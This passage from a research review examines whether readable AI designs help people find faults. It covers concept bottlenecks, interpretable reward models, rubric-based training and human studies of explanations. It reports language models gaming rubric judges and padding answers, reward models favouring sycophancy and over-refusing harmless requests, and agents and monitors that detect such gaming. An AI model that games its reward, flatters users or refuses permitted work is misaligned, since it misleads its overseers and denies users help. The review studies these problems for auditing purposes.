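Predicting hard concepts in sequence lowers accuracy by one point and takes about five times the training time, which seems worthwhile. But the result depends on having a complete list of concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that even hard concepts, including meaningless ones chosen at random, can carry more information about the data than expected when there are enough of them.

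When the list of concepts is incomplete, developers can add a side channel, a set of unnamed values that carry the information the concepts miss. This recovers accuracy but makes the model less readable. Havasi and colleagues estimate this loss with a completeness score, which divides the information the named concepts give about the answer by the information available from the concepts and the input together. Developers can infer from a low score that important concepts are missing, but not which ones. Researchers disagree about whether side channels also undermine corrections. Koh and colleagues warned that a person can't cleanly change one concept if the side channel carries it too, and Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) treat the channel itself as a source of leakage. But corrections still worked in Havasi and colleagues' hard-concept models.

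Measuring leakage doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test that starts with the concepts least related to the answer. If their learned values predict the answer better than their true values do, information has leaked into them. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) offers another measure, validated mainly on synthetic data. An auditor can use scores like these to see that the labels shouldn't be trusted, but not to identify what is leaking.

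*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is misguided. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model that isn't allowed to leak loses accuracy whenever the list lacks something important. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore considers some leakage benign, as long as the model's answers improve when people supply correct concepts. That standard is reasonable for a doctor who wants accurate answers and working corrections, but less useful to an auditor who wants to know what else the model relies on. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model with an incomplete list can't fully explain its predictions either. But developers could at least infer from its lower accuracy that a concept is missing, and leakage hides that signal.

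### What people do when they can see the concepts

Bogani and colleagues ran the best test of whether people notice wrong concepts. Participants sorted either ten emails into legitimate and fraudulent, or ten photographs of sparrows into two species. Some worked alone, some saw the model's answer, some also saw its six concepts, and the rest could change the concepts and watch the answer update. The model was right about eight of every ten items, and nobody learned whether their answers were correct.

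| What participants had | Emails sorted correctly | Sparrows sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

The small differences among the last three rows could be due to chance. The clearest sign that concepts helped people catch errors comes from the emails the model got wrong. Participants who saw fixed concepts classified 68% of these emails correctly, while those who saw only the answer classified 55% correctly. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the sparrow task produced no significant difference of this kind.

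In the email task, participants changed 22% of the wrong concept values and 9% of the right ones. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. The sparrow figures are more trustworthy because the researchers checked by hand that all six features were visible in every photograph, while whether an email shows "time pressure" is partly a matter of opinion. In both tasks, changing a value is an imperfect sign of noticing a mistake, because some people may have seen a mistake and not bothered to fix it, and others may have changed a correct value to see what would happen.

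About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. The others changed roughly 34% of the wrong values for emails and 51% for sparrows, the easier task, and either missed the rest or chose not to fix them. Sparrow sorters who made changes were more accurate overall than people who saw only the model's answer (86% against 79%), but people who make changes are probably more careful to begin with. On emails, making a correction didn't improve accuracy.

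Experts didn't do noticeably better in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025). Twelve people with dermatology expertise diagnosed skin conditions with a model that used 22 clinical concepts and was right about 70% of the images. Seven of them made 93 changes to the concepts, only 14 of which changed the model's answer. The changes generally improved the accuracy of the concept values or left it unchanged, but mostly didn't improve the model's diagnoses. When the experts left the concepts alone, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, which suggests they trusted it too much. Every expert could see the concepts, so the study can't show whether they would have done worse without them.

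The same researchers had 104 people play blackjack with advice from a model whose concepts included the total value of the player's cards, which anyone can check by adding them up. Players kept correcting about two concepts per hand when the model misread the cards, but made fewer and fewer corrections when it read them properly. In this study, people noticed errors reliably enough for their corrections to differ between the two cases. Seeing the concepts also improved their play, but being able to change them brought no significant further gain.

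Errors are harder to notice in a longer list of concepts. Furby and colleagues cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) in which participants preferred to see no more than 32 concepts, though the number a person can check accurately may well be lower. One response is to show people only some of the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) notes that the value of corrections depends on which concepts are chosen, and directs its simulated corrections to those most likely to change the answer. A shortlist would save effort, but it wouldn't help people notice a failure when the entry they are checking, such as "has spots: yes", looks correct.

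People seem to do better once they know that something is wrong. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants chose concepts to delete from a model after the data had changed and old associations no longer held. Their choices worked better than random deletions and almost as well as retraining. Participants had to diagnose and repair the problem, but the experimenters had already detected it for them.

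### Bottlenecked language models

Sun and colleagues built two kinds of bottlenecked language model. In their text classifiers, the final layer receives only scores for named concepts, between 208 and 476 of them depending on the dataset, so the prediction depends entirely on those scores. But the names may not describe accurately what the scores measure. ChatGPT proposed a set of concepts for each class, and another model scored how well each concept matched each training text. The researchers then set a score to zero whenever the concept belonged to a different class from the text. If a customer loved the lobster but gave a negative review because of the price, the training target for "amazing flavors" would be zero. This step raised accuracy by 3.5% on average, but it also made the concept scores reflect the text's class as well as its content, which is a form of leakage.

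One of their demonstrations may show the effect. They removed the concept "overpriced" from a classifier of Yelp reviews, and 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of these as complaining about the price. For the other 564, either this model missed the complaint or the "overpriced" concept had encoded something other than price.

A model that writes text needs far more information than a short list of concepts can hold, so Sun and colleagues' second design adds an unnamed layer beside the named one. The danger is that the model will do most of its work in the unnamed layer. To prevent this, they trained a small classifier to recover the concepts from the unnamed layer, and trained the layer to defeat it. They then tested the result by turning up one concept at a time and checking whether the model wrote about it. For a model whose concepts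 were encyclopedia categories, the results were:

| Version | Concept readings correct | Text follows the chosen concept |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra training | 99.3% | 21% |
| With the extra training | 99.2% | 76% |

This is probably the most important result for anyone who hopes to audit such a model by reading its concepts. The readings were equally accurate in both versions, but in the first the named concepts had little control over the text. An auditor couldn't have told the versions apart from the readings alone, but would have seen the difference at once by turning up a concept and reading the output.

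Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, is much larger. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, a developer's review, counts 33,732 known concepts with labels and 101,196 unknown ones, so three-quarters of the concepts had no name when training ended. The model also has a small correction term that belongs to neither group. These parts are hard to reconcile with the company's claim, in its design post *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, that the architecture "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts".

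These counts don't measure how much each part contributes to a prediction, and a few concepts could account for most of it. Guide Labs' technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, says that the share passing through concepts rather than the correction term grows as the models scale up, but this is encouraging only to the extent that the concepts involved have names. The company's *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes how its researchers found meanings for thousands of concepts after training, including British spelling and broken Unicode characters. That is useful, but it means interpreting a finished model, which the design was supposed to make unnecessary. The loss in capability seems modest, since Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as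 much computation.

Guide Labs has also published a demonstration of an audit, *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026). Its researchers start with a prompt that makes Steerling-8B write instructions for explosive devices. They identify the concepts that contributed to the answer, trace it to similar training documents, and suppress the concepts so that the model answers differently. The readable parts help with diagnosis and repair here, but the researchers already had a harmful output before they looked at the concepts.

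Newer designs are still meant to make auditing easier. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) presents one for text classifiers and compares it with Sun and colleagues' method on sorting news articles by topic. No published study appears to have had auditors search a bottlenecked language model for problems they hadn't been told about, whether or not they could see the concept names.

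## Does a readable reward model expose its own mistakes?

Someone who only reads a readable reward model's scores will rarely find its mistakes. A developer can see which part of a score went up, but the mistake usually lies in what made it go up. Most researchers who found such mistakes either knew about them in advance or compared the scores with an independent judgement. Readable parts have been more useful for tracing a fault to its source. The best example comes from an analysis of the votes that reward models learn from.

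### How a mistake gets into the score

A reward model is trained on pairs of answers that people have compared. For each pair, training reduces the loss −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the preferred answer, r₂ is the score of the other, and σ converts the difference into a probability that the preferred answer wins. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

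The loss depends only on which answer won, not on why people preferred it. If people chose longer answers because they contained more useful detail, a model can fit the votes by rewarding either detail or length, and the two are hard to tell apart until the model scores a long answer with no useful detail. Readable designs don't remove this ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues, for example, train their reward model on the same kind of votes with the same loss.

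Suppose a readable reward model adds up three parts, and a developer looks at its scores for two answers to a factual question:

| | Weight | Short, correct answer | Long, wrong answer | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.95 | +0.175 |
| Correctness | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.120 |
| Tone | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.080 |
| Total | | 0.670 | 0.805 | +0.135 |

Nothing on the card looks wrong unless she already knows which answer is right. If she does, she can see that the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, mostly because of the helpfulness score, but not why the wrong answer got 0.95 for helpfulness. It might contain more detail, or the score might respond to length, just as a value in a concept bottleneck can encode more than the concept it is named after.

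She can settle the question by editing an answer. She pads the correct one with sentences that repeat its content, and its helpfulness rises from 0.60 to 0.85, which lifts the total to 0.795. The padding added no new information, so the score must be responding to length. An ordinary reward model would have revealed this too, since its single score would also have risen. The card also shows that the rise came from helpfulness, while correctness and tone did not change.

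The card can also lead her to a bad repair. If she swaps the weights on helpfulness and correctness, the short answer wins by 0.73 to 0.715. But padding the short answer would still raise its score, to 0.805, so a language model trained on the new scores would still learn to pad.

### Four readable designs

ArmoRM, a 2024 model by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, works much like this scorecard. They noticed that most of its 19 ratings rose with verbosity and corrected each one for it. The fault was in the individual ratings, as in the example above, but researchers already knew that reward models favour longer answers, and seeing the fault requires comparing many answers. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* lists further weaknesses. Some of ArmoRM's concepts repeat one another, the ratings come unevenly from different datasets, and nobody evaluated the accuracy of the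 individual concepts. The lack of evaluation matters most to an auditor, who would be relying on a "helpfulness" rating that nobody had checked.

The bottleneck model in that paper has ten concepts, including correctness, safety and verbosity. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged which of two answers did better on each concept, and the reward model learned to reproduce those judgments. To reduce the number of labels needed, the researchers tested ways of choosing which concepts to label next. Their best method improved concept accuracy faster than random choice did, with similar accuracy on preferences. Concept accuracy here means agreement with GPT-4o, so if GPT-4o tends to rate long answers as more helpful, a perfectly accurate helpfulness concept will too.

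Zhang and colleagues build the score from SAE features instead, so they don't need to collect ratings for each part. Readability did not reduce accuracy. Their best model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, compared with 66.5 for ArmoRM and 71.8 for a strong ordinary model. To test whether they could control the scores, they multiplied the weight of the feature most closely tied to safety by a constant. Scores rose for good answers to safety prompts and hardly changed elsewhere.

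A label can hide a fault, even in a feature presented as a success. GPT-4o described feature 60427, which raises the score, as relating to communication, privacy and ethical considerations. But one of its three example passages is a stock closing line that invites the user to ask further questions, so the model may be rewarding polite boilerplate that the label describes as ethics. A single passage is weak evidence. A developer could check by adding the line to a few answers and comparing the scores, but she would probably only think to do this if she read the passages as well as the label.

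Written rubrics are the easiest of the four to read. A rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for mentioning its main side effect and 2 for advising a visit to the doctor. A language model judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the fraction of points earned, so an answer that misses only the side effect gets 0.7. Unlike a feature label, a criterion is the actual instruction the judge receives. Developers have trained many models on rubrics, so rubrics provide the best evidence on how readable rewards fail.

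None of the papers on the first three designs reports that a person or agent used the readable parts to search for an unknown fault. The papers measure accuracy and control, and present readability as an advantage.

### Were the faults planted, known or new?

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method built specifically for auditing rewards. It compares a language model before and after RLHF and reconstructs a reward that would explain the difference. To do this, it trains a scoring network to distinguish one answer by the trained model from four by the earlier model. It then splits the score into contributions from SAE features, which add up to the total. On models trained with known rewards, the reconstructed reward agreed with the true one on 84% to 88% of pairs.

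One way to find the features responsible for reward hacking is to flag any whose contribution on hacked answers differs from its usual contribution by more than two standard deviations. For a model with a length bias, this test flagged 22 features, which fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and list-like padding. A suspicion score based on these features was higher for a hacked answer than for a normal one 88% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple rule of thumb and 68% for the total reward.

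Beigi and colleagues write that the method finds these patterns "without being told what to look for". It does find the features this way, but it needs 100 to 500 examples that someone has already labelled as hacked. They concede that this limits its use against unexpected kinds of hacking, and all the kinds they tested, including length bias and excessive refusal, were well documented. The results are better evidence that the method helps diagnose and repair known faults. Penalising the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, and the model became slightly more likely to refuse harmful ones.

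*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) also starts from labelled failures, in this case those of reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. One model gave a score of 0.973 to a step requiring x to be at least 5 and at most −5. The researchers collected wrong steps with high scores and looked for SAE features that were unusually active on them. They then recalculated each score as an average over the values those features usually take, so that an answer could no longer raise its score by activating them. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on one set of problems and from 77.9% to 79.5% on an easier one. Adjusting random features had almost no effect, so the selected features did matter, but the researchers found them only after someone had checked the mathematics and identified the errors.

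In *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained small language models to be less toxic, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then inferred the reward from the models' answers. Their method gives a range of plausible rewards, and a wide range means the auditor shouldn't trust the result. When the researchers planted a fault by inserting irrelevant keywords into prompts, the inferred reward became less certain, as they had hoped. This is a useful warning, but nobody can read the inferred reward as an explanation, because its weights apply to unnamed dimensions of the model's internal representation.

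Bou and colleagues also found a fault they hadn't planted. When they trained a model with an early version of the inferred reward, the model learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, going off topic and stopping abruptly. This showed up in the training results and the model's text. Later versions of the reward, which drew on more data, didn't cause the problem.

In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to isolate features that make ordinary reward models reverse their preferences when the meaning of the text hasn't changed. They provoked the reversals themselves with paraphrases, inserted patterns and hidden triggers. Planted and provoked faults allow a fair comparison between auditors, as in auditing games where the model has learned to please a flawed reward model. None of these studies made that comparison with human auditors.

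### An open-ended search in a real reward model

The search that came closest to finding something new used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study an opaque reward model. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) trained SAEs on a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, which had learned from a public dataset of human preferences. They took the 2,000 pairs of answers with the largest score differences, estimated which of 32,000 features in a layer affected the score most, and removed the top 300 one at a time to measure the real effect. They then wrote new answers to test what they thought each feature did.

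Some of the reward model's preferences were absurd. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a statement that Paris is the capital of France raised its score. So did telling the user "You're right. I'm wrong" when the original answer was correct, which resembles, on a small scale, the sycophancy that OpenAI had to remove from ChatGPT in 2025. Including a web address lowered an answer's score so much that an unrelated fact about Paris scored higher. Removing the relevant features usually closed only part of the score gap, so the feature labels didn't fully explain these preferences.

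A reader asked whether the same tinkering would have worked without the SAE. Developers already look at high-scoring answers, guess what they have in common and test the guess by editing, which is how they discovered length bias. The reply was that features help people think of hypotheses and show whether an edit has accidentally changed something else. This is plausible, but nobody ran the comparison. Another reader then counted strings in the training data and found that "https://" appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the preferred answer in 199. This imbalance is probably why the reward model gives lower scores to answers with web addresses. The count takes seconds to run, but the reader thought of it only after the features had pointed to web addresses.

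The reward model was also weak, even by 2024 standards. The researchers thought a better one would have fewer such quirks, so the search may have been unusually easy.

### Faulty votes in preference data

If a reward model's faults come from the votes it learns from, an auditor can look for them in those votes. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, turn each pair of answers into a list of differences. They subtract one answer's text embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning) from the other's and train a small SAE on the results. The SAE has 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. A language model describes each feature, and the researchers drop any description that fails to predict the feature on new pairs. They then estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

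They applied this to seven datasets, including LMArena, a public website where people compare chatbots. The strongest preference on LMArena was against refusals, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Avoiding sexual content lowered it by 14 points. The researchers read the pairs behind the refusal feature and found that the refusals were mostly correct. Users had asked for something toxic, one model had declined, the other had often complied, and people overwhelmingly voted for the other model's answer.

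The researchers then reversed the votes on up to 1,000 of the pairs where this feature was strongest and trained reward models on the result. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. The models' other abilities didn't get worse.

The harm was already known. Movva and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that training on LMArena data made models less safe, and another group had noticed the unsafe votes by having language models describe the data and then clustering the descriptions. The readable features added a link from the harm to particular votes, which made it easy to repair. They also did better than Inverse Constitutional AI, a method that asks a language model to propose principles that would explain the votes. That method missed the unsafe preferences and found fewer significant preferences overall. This is good evidence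 that readable parts can help with diagnosis and repair. The evidence for detection is mixed, since one simpler method missed the problem and another caught it.

The same study shows how a feature's description can mislead. In a dataset called Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. When the researchers read the examples, they saw that sustainability had nothing to do with the prompts. A developer who read only the label might instead conclude that the raters didn't care about the environment, though three-quarters of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on this data could learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who ask about it.

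This kind of analysis will also miss some preferences. The features captured about two-thirds of what an ordinary reward model could learn from the votes. Three outside researchers rated 41 of 47 predictive features as helpful, but they were judging the features' descriptions, and nobody asked them to find a problem.

### How models game a rubric

A rubric states the reward in plain English, but models still learn to exploit it. The most detailed study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), trained a small language model to answer medical and scientific questions. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that often credits criteria an answer doesn't meet. In others it was the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its marks weren't used in training.

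With the weak judge, the reward kept climbing while the panel's marks levelled off. All three panel members disagreed with this judge on a growing share of the criteria it had just begun to credit. The share rose from 39% to 65% during training in medicine, and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 28%. The panel agrees with human experts about as well as they agree with one another, though it can still be wrong.

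The weak judge had to explain every mark, so each mistake came with a written explanation. The researchers found the mistakes by comparing the judge's marks with the panel's, and only then used the explanations to sort them. Of 53,447 wrong credits, 36% went to answers that met only part of a criterion, and 35% to answers where the judge treated something unstated as present. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a loose match of topic. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes an extreme version called vacuous credit, in which an answer that contains none of the required content earns a high mark for empty assurances or generic safety advice.

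*Rubric Dropout* (2026) likewise measures gaming as a growing gap between the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. This likelihood rises as the model learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, it stopped rising at about the point where the panel's marks peaked, though nothing in the reward indicated a problem. A developer could use this number to decide when to stop training, without reading any of the marks.

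An AI agent can also catch gaming by reading the training records. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge by adding a secret bonus to its scores for particular words, self-praise, blessings or a certain format. The language model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. Their agent received the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from these six runs, but not the bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what had changed and narrowed down when the change began. It detected gaming in all six runs. The gaming began between steps 68 and 478, and the agent's estimates of the starting step were off by an average of 20 steps. General-purpose coding agents also detected gaming in all six runs, but their estimates of when it began were less accurate.

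A simpler monitor that looked at one step at a time missed three of the six. When given the scores, it missed the same three and dated the others less accurately. Comparing answers over time seems to have been what mattered. Wang and colleagues didn't test the agent without the rubrics, so the experiment can't show whether the readable criteria helped. It also can't provide a false alarm rate, because gaming occurred in every run they compared.

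A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model before and after training with the strong judge. Panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

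Here the readable criteria did help explain the failure. The researchers sorted 12,956 criteria by what they asked for and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being accurate or leaving something out. Training on such rubrics would favor long answers full of claims, which is what this model wrote. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, because nobody retrained the model with a better balance of criteria.

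A careful reader could in principle have predicted the problem, because this imbalance, unlike the weights inside a neural network, was visible before training began. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in rubrics before any model trains on them, whereas earlier remedies acted during training. It is less clear whether people would spot the defects unaided. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a widely used medical test, and 76.1% of the weight in those rubrics also goes to things an answer should include.

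## Do people catch more errors when they can see how a model works?

Seeing how a model works doesn't reliably help people catch its errors. In controlled experiments, it helped when a mistake was easier to spot in the explanation than in the task itself. People caught fewer errors when the explanation distracted them from the case they were judging or contained only reasons to accept the model's answer. The participants priced apartments, solved mazes, checked facts and judged image classifiers. None of them worked with a language model aligned by a legible method, so the results apply to such methods only by analogy.

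### A pricing formula in plain view

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices in New York, most of them with the help of a simple model. Some participants saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw the same predictions without the formula, so any difference between the groups had to come from seeing it.

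To test whether people would catch a mistake, the researchers included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula did not account for this odd combination, so its predicted price was far too high. People who could see the formula had everything they needed to work out why, but in the first experiment they corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction. The same happened in the second experiment, which used lower prices, and in the fourth.

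The effect was small. The test statistics imply a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.35 in the other two. If you paired people at random across the two groups, the person without the formula would have corrected the price more in about 55% to 60% of pairs.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is information overload, since people busy reading numbers may not notice a strange layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price. Those who saw the formula guessed accurately, so they already had a high number in mind. Those who didn't see it wrongly assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, and guessed lower.

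The later experiments help separate these causes. In the third, people priced every apartment before they saw any model, and the gap disappeared. In the fourth, people didn't guess the model's prediction, but the gap came back, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. The gap disappeared again when a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. That remedy is simple, but somebody has to know which cases are unusual before writing the warning. The researchers suggest training a second model to flag them.

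The formula did help people predict what the model would do, but only when it had two terms. Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes are therefore different skills. In the first two experiments, participants who saw an eight-term formula predicted the model badly and made the largest pricing errors of anyone who had the model's help. Steerling-8B has 33,000 named concepts, far more than the eight terms in that formula.

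The researchers could see from the formula that the model would overvalue bathrooms, so they chose the three-bathroom apartment. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. The formula helped them predict where the model would fail, although it hindered people who were pricing one apartment after another. An auditor's work is more like the researchers' task. But the researchers had built the model, and nobody tested whether someone new to it could have found the weakness by reading the formula.

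### Data scientists and quality testers

Two groups of researchers tested something closer to an audit. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, and a tool for inspecting it. They asked questions designed to expose six problems. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average, so the predicted chance of a high income jumped at 38.

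On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Most of these successes came on two problems that required little insight into the model. Ten of the 11 participants doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight realised that 20 misclassified people were too few to suggest improvements. The other four problems were faults the researchers had put into the data, which participants found in only 11 of 44 attempts. One participant saw the jump at 38, couldn't explain it, and decided that it made sense.

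Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some saw charts with scrambled labels that made the least important inputs appear to matter most. This lowered their confidence in the model but didn't significantly change how ready they thought it was for use. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model as ready.

The survey is also one of the few studies to compare a readable model with a tool for explaining a complex one. Half the participants had a model that can be drawn as one curve per input. The rest had a more complex model and SHAP, a tool that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs. Those with the readable model answered questions about the charts more accurately, and scrambled labels made them more sceptical. That favours building readable models, but every participant saw charts, so the study can't show whether either approach is better than no explanation.

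In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling image classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's answers, and heat maps showing which parts of each image had influenced those answers. They then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. One model had learned to recognise animals by the background. Most participants said its heat maps didn't highlight what they had expected, which was the right clue to the fault, but their median ratings were still 2 or 3, and some recommended the model. They gave lower ratings to a model trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1 or 2, mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong.

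That study had no group without heat maps. A follow-up with 200 people did. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared a sound dog classifier with one that relied on a spurious cue, meaning something in the image that has no real connection to the breed. They told only some participants about the possible cues. The median willingness to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), was:

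| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that no method worked for people who hadn't been warned, because none led them to reject the faulty model. That is fair for a company deciding what to sell, but a little harsh as a judgment of the explanations.

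People rated the two models the same when they saw no explanation. Heat maps or concept scores made them more hesitant about the faulty model, which they rated a point lower. Training examples made them warier of both models but no better at telling which was faulty.

Only people who had been warned and had concept scores decided against the faulty model. These scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies, so someone has to think of the cue first. In a separate test on hand x-rays, the researchers trained a model to rely on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. Its scores for the ordinary clinical concepts were indistinguishable from a sound model's. A list of concepts chosen in advance likewise misses any cue left off it, whether the list is used in a reading tool or a concept bottleneck. Heat maps had the opposite weakness, since they often highlighted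 the tag even when the model ignored it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. Its evidence is a computed measure of how much explanations differ between sound and faulty models. A difference shows that the explanations contain a sign of the fault, but not that a person would notice it.

### What happens when language models explain themselves

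Language models can explain any answer fluently, including a wrong one. The danger is overreliance, which means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. There were 25 people in each group:

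| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the full reasoning made people accept more right answers and did not change how often they accepted wrong ones. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points, and arguments on both sides lowered it by about seven. These figures are milder than the paper's claim that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven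 points could easily be chance. The two-sided format is promising, but this study is too small to establish that it works.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a much larger effect. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles, about 30% of which were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three paragraphs closest in wording to the answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. The last column below is estimated from the other figures and the 30% error rate.

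| What people could see | Time per judgement | Answers accepted | Judgements correct | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% |
| An explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% |

The explanation roughly halved the share of errors that people caught. The gap was 1.18 standard deviations compared with the whole article and 1.78 compared with the paragraphs, several times the effect of the pricing formula. The problem didn't show up in overall accuracy, which hardly differed because people with explanations also rejected fewer right answers.

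The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage, though. The researchers instructed the language model to justify the answer it was given, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct. The model sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway. The result shows what happens when people mistake advocacy for a check, and an honest checker might have done better. The harm was also concentrated in answers that drew on several parts of an article. For simple facts, such as the location of a study, accuracy was similar in all three groups.

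The two studies differ in what the explanation replaced. Palod and colleagues' participants had no other information to judge by, so an explanation could do little damage, whereas Irons and colleagues' participants lost access to the article. In the fact-checking task in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants read a claim, the AI's verdict and stated certainty, and then an explanation, and they could also open two documents that the AI had used. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes a fact-checking study where participants had evidence available, reports that explanations didn't increase overreliance compared with no explanation. Participants often used the evidence to recognise explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

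An earlier experiment fits this pattern. According to Palod and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Contradictions within an explanation, which a reader can spot without knowing the answer, also reduced it. For an auditor, the equivalent of a source is the model's actual behaviour. Labels are probably safest when she reads them alongside transcripts and tests, and riskiest when she relies on them instead.

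### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people accept explanations they could have checked when checking seems to take more effort than it is worth. Suppose an assistant is wrong one time in five, and catching an error is worth 50 cents to its user. Checking an answer is then worth 10 cents on average. If the effort feels like 15 cents' worth, she will accept the answer without checking. An explanation that cuts the effort to 5 cents' worth makes checking worthwhile, but one that takes as long to check as the task itself gives her no more reason to check.

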